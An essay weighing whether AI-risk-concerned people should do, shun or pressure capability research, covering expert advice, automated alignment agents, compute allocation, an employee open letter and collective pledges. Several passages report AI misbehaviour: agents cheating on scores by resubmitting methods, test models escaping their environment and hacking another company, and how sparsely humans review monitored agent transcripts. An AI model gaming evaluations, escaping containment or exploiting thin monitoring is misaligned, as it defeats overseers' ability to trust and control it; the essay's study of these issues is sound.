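For *Anonymous advice*, the charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed for their views on doing AI capability work, and published the 11 answers it received. Four respondents were against it or skeptical by default. The other seven mostly said that it depends, though two or three of them thought an individual's capability work usually does little harm.

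Expert 9 argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has "double the amount of impact", because she speeds up alignment and also buys time. Expert 8, by contrast, estimated that one more capability researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Expert 8 considered this much smaller than the benefit of having someone aware of the risks rise to influence in the field.

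Experts 8 and 9 differ less in their reasoning than in whom they have in mind. Expert 9 described a small field in which individual top researchers contribute a large part of the progress, while Expert 8 described an average member of a large field. Doubling might be right for an irreplaceable top researcher, but not for an ordinary engineer. Expert 8 also said that the argument does not apply to large companies and funders, since their choices move many people at once.

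Others thought that the kind of work matters more than the label. Expert 6 would avoid work that removes a likely bottleneck to human-level AI, such as making large models more efficient to train, unless it clearly benefited alignment or the researchers disclosed it carefully. This expert added that students hardly need to worry, because most student projects don't matter much. Expert 5 objected most to publishing advances and making AI look profitable, and would accept a job only at a company that does neither and is not pushing the edge of capabilities. Expert 11 would decide based on whether an employee could improve trust between the leading companies. A 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it would be enough to justify a capability job there, but a 0.1% reduction might not be.

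Several of the experts saw capability jobs as training. Expert 1 thought the skills junior researchers gain probably outweigh the harm they contribute to, and advised looking for jobs on safety teams before assuming that the only alternative to a pure capability job was no job. Expert 1 had also noticed that people at capability companies tend to come to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that motivated reasoning and conformity were the cause. Expert 4 would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk was overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them when they joined. The suggested remedy was to keep friends who worry about AI and to keep reading about the risk.

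A plan to learn in capabilities and then move to safety therefore depends on whether the person eventually makes the move. Suppose a researcher can either spend ten years on safety or spend two at a capability company and become 50% more productive in safety for the other eight. Those eight years would be worth twelve years of her ordinary work. If she might never move to safety, the detour is worthwhile only if the chance that she does is above 83%, even before subtracting for her contribution to capabilities. That chance could be much lower if she would gain more skill or had no safety job on offer at the start. Nobody has published figures on how many people with such plans move to safety, and the advisers' warnings rest on personal observation.

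### 150 engineers at Anthropic

Most of these arguments are about individuals choosing their own jobs, but managers can reassign many people at once. In August 2026, Anthropic said that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to work on security, reliability and privacy.

The engineers had been building products rather than doing capability research, and they did not go into safety research. Their move therefore didn't change the number of researchers in either field, although at first it looks like a large transfer from the commercial side of an AI company to safety.

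The move may still affect both safety and capability research. Better security makes it harder for criminals or a hostile government to steal a dangerous model, although it also protects the company's trade secrets. Better reliability may mean little more than fewer outages. Having fewer product engineers could slow revenue growth, and revenue pays for the computing power that safety and capability researchers both use. But a serious security failure could cost the company far more than a delayed product, so a purely commercial employer might have made the same decision.

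Even if Glass.ai's broad count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March was too low, as the company maintained, 150 is a large number of people to find without hiring anyone. Anthropic could do it because product engineers already have most of the skills needed for security and reliability work. Alignment research requires more retraining and a mentor. But hiring managers told MATS that a company's existing engineers are the best people to build known safety methods into a product. If Anthropic had given that job to 20 of the 150, safety would have gained 20 people without taking any from capability research.

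## Are people still the scarce input when AI does the research?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running an experiment and reading the results. A company can add an agent by running another copy of the same model, without recruiting or training anyone. It can also switch that copy from improving a chatbot's coding to testing the chatbot for deception by changing the copy's instructions. This seems to remove the shortage of researchers that the talent argument assumes.

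But AI agents need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and people have to decide what the agents should work on and whether to believe their results. Chips and human attention used for one project aren't available for another at the same time. Safety and capability research would therefore still compete, but more for chips and people who can judge research than for people who can carry it out.

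Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks automated alignment research is important because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar hope in 2023, when it set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer. Jan Leike, the team's former co-leader, still thinks building one is much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly.

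Companies can use the same agents to speed up capability research. Carlsmith points out that the time AI systems have for alignment work still matters, even if they do most or all of it.

### Researchers at $4 an hour

One experiment has compared agents with experienced safety researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. It would then try again after seeing its own score and the other agents' results.

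A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a safety result from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on them. Closing half the gap on each of two tests scores 0.5, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other scores only 0.3, so an agent gained little by improving on one test and neglecting the rest. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, which ruled out methods with a large alignment tax.

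For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the chips for their experiments, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

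The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both helped and passed the capability check, so the agents only had to score above zero. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labor, not as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

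They also tried a task closer to the one Carlsmith has in mind, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little time, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the faults that Sonnet was trying to fix.

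A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The same agents would be doing capability research if a company replaced the safety tests with tests of coding or mathematics. They might even do it better, because a company can usually find out quickly whether a model has improved at mathematics. Chen and colleagues expect some of the more serious alignment failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. The agents also have no score to improve if nobody has built a test for a fault.

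### Who checks the work?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

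Anthropic based the 26% estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk in using AI to rate work AI has done. The estimate also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads many easy tasks while people do the few that decide what happens next, 26% overstates its contribution. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, and this figure comes from one.

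Anthropic's figures also show that people look at very little of the agents' work. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million a week, so people see roughly one in every one to two million through this system. They also see the agents' work when they use it, but nobody could read more than a tiny part of it.

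The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If agents do 90% of a job ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the job takes 19% as long (10% for the people and 9% for the agents), which is about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only make it ten times as fast.

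Safety research could gain less from agents than capability research does, because more of it may depend on human judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise. Even without sabotage, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. Capability researchers are more likely to notice such errors, because the model does badly on its tests.

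Suppose, using invented figures, agents can do 90% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, in each case ten times as fast as people. Capability research then goes 5.3 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, safety researchers will have done only about a third as much work as they would have without agents. To make up the difference, the field would need nearly three times as many people. Automation can therefore make the shortage of safety researchers worse even though it makes each of them more productive.

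Automation also changes how much work shifts when a researcher switches fields. If a project needs nine hours of routine work and one hour of expert judgment, a researcher who does everything herself finishes four in a forty-hour week. If agents do the routine work, she can finish forty. Her move from capabilities to safety then shifts forty projects a week instead of four, although her share of her field's work stays the same because her colleagues have agents too. Competition for her judgment is as strong as ever, but her ability to write code and run experiments hardly matters because her old employer can replace it for a few dollars an hour.

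Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, The Decoder reports. People would still choose the direction of the research, so each person's choice between safety and capabilities would direct the work of hundreds of people.

### Can more labor make up for too few chips?

If AI agents make research labor plentiful, chips may become the limit on progress, depending on how well labor can replace them. A researcher short of chips can design her experiments more carefully, or use small experiments to predict the result of a large one. But she may eventually have to test her idea at full scale.

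Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula for the research effort that a company gets from compute *K* and labor *L* is

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

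This example assumes, for simplicity, that labor and compute have equal weight. The table shows how research effort changes if compute stays fixed while agents multiply the supply of labor.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
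| 0 | No change | No change |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, 2.58 and −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate suggests that research labor can easily replace compute, and the second suggests that it can't replace compute at all.

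Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, headcounts and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If cheaper compute caused all of this increase, the companies must have been able to replace people with compute easily, which gives the estimate of 2.58.

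But their models were also growing, and a company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while a leading model needs a hundred times as much compute, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. The second estimate therefore uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to full scale, rather than raw compute. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies did not replace experiments with more people, which suggests that people and experiments are of little use without each other.

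Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This particularly weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, which makes it difficult to learn how companies trade off experiments against people. The first estimate is doubtful because accounting for model size changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

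Later models have not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labor can replace human labor. It treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest, but it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments stops progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for shortages of human labor, data, and compute for experiments, for training, and for running the agents, any of which could limit progress.

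However, the two estimates have much the same consequence for the talent argument. Before agents, with equal amounts of compute and labor in the formula, losing 1% of the researchers cuts research effort by 0.5%. Once agents have multiplied the supply of labor by 100, losing the same people cuts it by less than 0.01% whichever estimate is right. The effect is small either because labor can replace compute and the people who left are a tiny part of the labor, or because it can't and labor no longer limits progress. Persuading capability researchers to leave would then do almost nothing to slow capabilities, unless they have judgment that the agents can't supply.

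### Taking compute from customers or from research

If chips are the scarce input, safety research needs a larger share of them, which has to come from someone else. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two possible sources, capability research and customers. It covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses the top human experts. Its model does not depend on how many people work in safety or capability research.

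At the start, capability research has 50% of the company's compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses. If its share changes from 50 to *x*, its speed is multiplied by

(*x*/50)^½

Doubling safety's share at the expense of capability research lowers *x* from 50 to 45. The square root of 45/50 is 0.949, so capability research slows by about 5%. If the compute comes from customers instead, capability research doesn't slow, but customers get less service. Gan also values service by the square root of its compute, so cutting that compute from 45 to 40 reduces the value of service by 1 − (40/45)^½, or 5.7%.

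| Source of the extra 5% of compute | Speed of capability research | Delay at the end of 18 months | Value of current service to customers | Speed of safety learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | −5.1% | About 18 days | No immediate change | +21% |
| Half from each | −2.5% | About 9 days | −2.8% | +21% |
| Customers | No change | None | −5.7% | +21% |

In the model, doubling safety's compute speeds up learning by only 21%, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Even so, that 21% gain in safety progress is much larger than the 5% slowdown in capabilities.

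Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each level of capability, an advantage not shown in the table. Gan finds that when safety already has about 15% of the compute, moving another unit to it from capability research removes 25% more risk than moving a unit from customers.

Taking compute from capability research may also hurt customers more in the end than taking it from them directly, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot by waiting, and it is better to take the compute from them now. If the chips were built for training and don't suit customers' needs, customers lose little by waiting, and it is better to take the compute from capability research. In the main scenario, the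 two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. They would end up with 95% if they could use all the freed chips and 45% if they could use none.

These results depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the starting shares. In the main scenario, the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, and there is only one company, with a deadline used in place of rivals.

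Some plausible changes reverse the answer. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute, it should give up some of its share regardless of what customers could do with the freed chips, because each percentage point it loses causes less delay when its share is that large. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for other uses. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone could account for less than 64%.

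The answer also changes if safety research depends mainly on human thought. If nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, doubling safety's compute speeds it up by only 4%. Capability research is then again the better place to take compute from in every case, because slowing it gives safety researchers more time, which helps them more than extra chips do. The extra time is less useful if safety research achieves little however it is done. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking compute from capability research removes less risk than taking it from customers, because a slower company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

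A regulator in the model who must choose fixed shares without knowing how safety research works usually loses little, at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the main case. If the regulator also doesn't know whether safety work advances capabilities, the loss can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed chips. Safety work that speeds up capabilities brings benefits to customers sooner, so a regulator who knew about this spillover could give safety a larger share.

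### What companies have promised

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The pledge didn't cover compute the company would buy later, so it was smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount, in constant use for four years, would be only 3.7% of all the compute available over that time.

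The Superalignment team, which was to use the promised compute, collapsed in 2024, less than a year after the pledge. OpenAI has not published how much of that compute its safety researchers received. The pledge gave outsiders no way to check whether OpenAI kept it, and a team without its managers' backing had little chance of enforcing it against colleagues who wanted the same chips.

Anthropic now publishes a figure but makes no such promise. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. Safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research was 12%, so the company seems to use agents relatively more for safety than for its other research. It calls these estimates conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise. By Gan's square-root rule, doubling the 6% by taking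 compute from all the other research would slow that research by about 3%.

Some proposals would go much further. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an illustrative slowdown in which a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and gives customers 51%, leaving 29% for safety and everything else. By the square-root rule, this would slow capability research by about 45%. Customers would gain compute, since they had at most 34% before. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also propose moving resources from the riskiest research into safer automation or wider use of existing AI, but only if automated research passes a danger threshold set in advance.

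In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, forum user ptd (2026) suggests a smaller step that companies might accept. They would give safety 25% of their compute by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at 169. ptd takes the 25% from the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that often goes to safety, which is a weak guide to what AI safety needs. ptd concedes that 25% isn't enough so close to 210, the score at which the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass top experts. The proposal is meant to get companies used to binding commitments before they face stricter ones.

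All these schemes require distinguishing safety compute from capability compute. Gan notes that Anthropic runs its compute as one pool, and that its 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A company under a limit would have a strong incentive to label preference training as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research be mislabeled, and they would largely ignore work that uses little compute.

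A limit of this kind restricts experiments but not hiring, so a company could keep every capability researcher it has. Some might want to leave anyway. A researcher who waits weeks for chips on a capability team has a good reason to join a safety team that has chips to spare, even if she isn't convinced that AI is dangerous.

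## Should people worried about AI risk treat capability researchers as opponents?

Safety and capability researchers often work for the same companies and go to the same parties. To show how odd this is, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers in 2022 to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as parts of one fossil fuel community, in which Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Many people in AI safety think the best hope is to delay superintelligence until somebody knows how to align it. Alexander asked why they didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies.

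Part of his answer was that people worried about superintelligence had helped found and fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, people who believed in Anthropic's caution supplied most of the $580 million it raised in one early funding round. People worried about AI risk still join these companies. Carlsmith, for instance, joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later left to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models.

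Alexander saw this as a kind of alliance and thought breaking it would gain little. The companies fund their safety teams well and let them study the latest models, but they could stop doing both. Safety research also needs recruits, most of whom are students, academics and open-source programmers who feel neutral or friendly towards it. If safety researchers fought to stop AI research, these people might see them the way Texan oilmen see environmentalists.

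### Who would slow down?

Alexander also worried that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies susceptible to shame. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044, given that Facebook's chief executive had called warnings of existential risk irresponsible.

The dates were made up, but they show that the answer depends on how far behind the less careful company is and how much more dangerous it would be. Suppose that each extra year of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5%. Four years would cut it by 19%, so the delay would be worthwhile only if Facebook, given the same preparation, was less than 1.23 times as dangerous as OpenAI. Alexander allowed that the real gap might be thirty years, in which case the delay would be worthwhile even if Facebook was up to 4.7 times as dangerous. In May 2026, a commenter on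 a proposed pause estimated that the companies they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders. With a five-month gap, slowing only the careful companies would raise the risk if their rivals were just over 2% more dangerous.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, answered Alexander by questioning whether the companies are in an arms race. In her game, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. If neither builds, both get zero. A player who builds loses one unit. If only one player builds and nothing goes wrong, that player takes ten units from the other. If either builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose ten. The table shows one player's expected result.

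| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | I build alone | We both build | Only my rival builds | My best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what my rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Hold back |

With these stakes, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, each player would rather stop if sure that the other will too. Even at 0%, both do better if neither builds, but each would break an agreement that nobody enforced. The thresholds depend on Grace's invented stakes, so they can't be used to judge how dangerous AI would have to be in reality. But they do show that a rival may be building only because he expects everyone else to.

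In another of Grace's models, each company divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of its safety work also protects its rival's system. She chose numbers that seem to favor racing, with only a 7% chance of doom from an unaligned AI and a rival that does no safety work. The company still does best by putting everything into safety. It gives up any chance of finishing first, but it gets its rival halfway to a safe system. Grace doubts that these models are very good, and argues only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people assume.

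### The case for pressure

Some of Alexander's allies regarded any attempt to slow AI as a betrayal of friends in capability research, a description Grace rejected. Capability researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. Pressing for caution therefore serves the aims of many of the people it seems to attack. Grace added that asking for more care violates nobody's rights, because nobody has a moral right to endanger the world. In her view, safety researchers who fear retaliation from the companies should say so instead of calling their restraint cooperation.

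She also thought that stigma could work without a treaty or universal agreement. Countries barely pursue human cloning, for instance, although it could be valuable and they have not explicitly agreed to avoid it. A norm can survive even if few people believe in it, as long as the rest fear being shamed for breaking it. But AI has richer backers than cloning ever had. Leading AI researchers can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an Axios report relayed by 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026). Stigma might deter students more, because they have not yet been offered that kind of money.

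Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, argued heatedly about this around the time of Alexander's essay. One asked why the movement welcomed capability researchers to its events when many members thought capability work was among the most harmful work anyone could do. This person would have shunned the researchers like lobbyists for nuclear arms makers, and gave an example of social pressure working: people had become vegan because of pressure from friends they admired. Others replied that the safety community was far too small to ostracize the larger field, and that capability work was often the best training for safety work. One reader decided to tell capability researchers that their work was very harmful but remain cordial with them.

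When somebody asked for second thoughts four years later, one participant conceded that the other side had been closer to the truth, but said that both sides should have started by asking whether anyone could draw a clear line between the two kinds of research. Anyone who wanted to shun capability researchers would have to decide, for example, whether the people who developed RLHF counted as capability researchers.

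Another form of pressure is a direct appeal to resign. *Do you work at an AI lab?* tells staff that they are free to quit today. One reader put the chance of AI killing everyone above 50% but still disagreed, because they expected the replacements to be less worried. The reader preferred worried staff to stay until many of them could jointly press their bosses for a pause.

A public resignation can matter even if the company fills the post, because it shows outsiders how seriously an insider takes the danger. *A frontier AI company should shut down* applies this argument to whole companies. If a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it could not make its product safe, governments would surely notice, even if competitors carried on. The argument is weaker for one employee. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 made the news (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic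 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), but if dozens of others followed him quietly, each would get less attention than he did.

### Persuading them, or paying them

The 2022 plan to recruit every capability researcher into safety relied on friendly persuasion, but it also drew practical objections. A critic noted that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019, and that the field had hundreds of thousands of people, counting engineers. Talking to each of them would take hundreds of thousands of hours, perhaps millions. The 600 technical safety researchers counted in 2025 work about 1.2 million hours a year in total, so the campaign could take most of their working time for a year.

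A supporter of the plan replied that if fewer than 1,000 people matter, it would take only about twenty people a year to spend forty hours with each of them. But these researchers also have the most to lose by switching. The critic pointed out that they enjoy high pay, prestige and interesting problems, and that several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds. Those who did agree would have found few safety jobs or mentors. Hearing how powerful AI could become might even lead some people to hurry to build it first.

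The critic thought persuasion would work better after an event that made people receptive, such as an accident or a startling advance. The supporter liked this idea and suggested writing up the best arguments in the meantime and testing them on less important audiences.

Funders can also influence capability researchers. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by paying for AI work, even if some of it sped up progress. The funder's arrival might turn the field towards safety, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015). He also favored bringing more talented people into AI generally, because he expected them to improve the chances of every project, including safety projects. He was highly uncertain whether faster AI progress would raise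 or lower existential risk overall.

Christiano's view assumes that a funder influences the priorities of the people it pays. But the company could instead influence a funder that comes to depend on its success, and a company can outgrow its early backers. Anthropic, with its safety-minded founders and backers, is the closest thing to a test of Christiano's assumption.

### What capability researchers signed in July 2026

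Employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) the week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The signers warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version of the page lists 1,171 signers, and Simon Willison later quoted 1,324.

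Many signers of the frontier lab employees' open letter are people whom a campaign against capability research would have targeted. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive. At least five OpenAI signers give pretraining as their job in a copy of the list saved on July 28 (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Another OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder (reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

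| Company | Signers | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were five times as likely to sign as Google's, which fits Christiano's idea that safety-minded founders and funders can shape a workforce. But the difference may only mean that people worried about AI risk chose to work there. It is also unclear from the figures whether Anthropic made the rest of the field more careful or just gave it another strong competitor.

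The shares are weak evidence about capability researchers as a group. The signers also include recruiters, salespeople and many safety researchers, and hundreds list no job title or only "member of technical staff". People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

Signing also committed people to little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signers called for neither a stop nor a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks one is necessary for survival. A stronger letter would probably have had fewer signers, but Nate Soares complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately.

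Most signers had little to fear from their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026), and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the July 28 list signed anonymously, so nearly a quarter apparently saw some risk in using their names.

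Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to changing jobs. Signers even had a reason to continue the same work, since the letter says that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. Reuters reported in September on employees who said that the labs reward building models above urging caution. Coxon signed and did leave, but nobody seems to have counted how many other signers have since left capability work. The letter is good evidence that many capability researchers would accept a slower pace if it applied to everyone, but poor evidence that they would join a safety team.

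Researchers have had some effect on company policy, but companies still set the limits. According to the Axios report relayed by 72news.ru, researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working more closely with legislators in several states. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that the company said its investigation had confirmed the breach, while a member of Congress said it looked like OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

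Newcomers probably have less influence than the famous names on the letter. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against relying on a job at an AI company to sound the alarm, because companies share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, and a whistleblower gets only one chance.

### Stopping together

If researchers would slow down only when others do, someone has to get them to slow down at the same time. In May 2026, before the letter, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop working on capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves *N* and *K* to be set after a survey of what employees would accept.

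An organizer would check that each signer worked at one of the companies but keep the names secret until the condition was met. The public would see only running totals for unnamed companies. A researcher could therefore sign without risking her job for a protest that never happened, and could tell from the totals when she might soon have to act. The proposal followed the example of biologists who gave up their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

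Capability researchers can largely avoid being replaced if they leave together. Suppose the companies employ 2,000 of them, and 100 equally good people elsewhere could step in within six months. If one researcher leaves, her employer can easily find a substitute. If 500 leave at once, the companies can replace at most 100 of them, or 20%. Hiring from each other won't help, because their rivals are short of people too. They also have little reason to train someone new to cover a six-month absence.

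In this example, capability research loses a fifth of its people for six months. If progress is proportional to headcount, that delays it by about five weeks. The proposal's author hopes the publicity will have a larger effect, since researchers who give up pay to slow AI down would be more convincing than those who sign a letter.

The proposal's weak point is that enough people must sign at *every* company it names: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. On the July 28 list, only 18 of the letter's signers worked anywhere other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and at least ten of those worked for companies outside the seven. Had every signer made the pledge instead, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have had at most eight pledges between them. At least one of the three would have had no more than two, so the condition would have failed for any *N* above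 two. The comparison is a little unfair, because few employees of a Chinese company would sign a request to the US government. But a walkout might be even harder for them, since the author expects them to face more government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. Many foreign researchers in the United States would have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor if dismissed.

Leaving out the companies where few people would sign makes the pledge easier to trigger but lets those companies catch up. If they are two to five months behind, a walkout much longer than that could put them in the lead.

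*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published since then on Alexander's blog, makes a similar argument. It says that if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate because it could hardly replace them. Suppose Altman told OpenAI's staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, saying that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. The staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried to build one. OpenAI could then hold back without fearing that Anthropic would get ahead, although Meta or DeepSeek still might. American law protects employees who act together over working conditions, but gives much less protection to a strike over the dangers of AI in general.

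This approach treats capability researchers as possible allies against the pressure on their own employers, since their scarcity gives them influence. They may not keep that influence, because the post warns that self-improving AI could start making them obsolete as early as next year.
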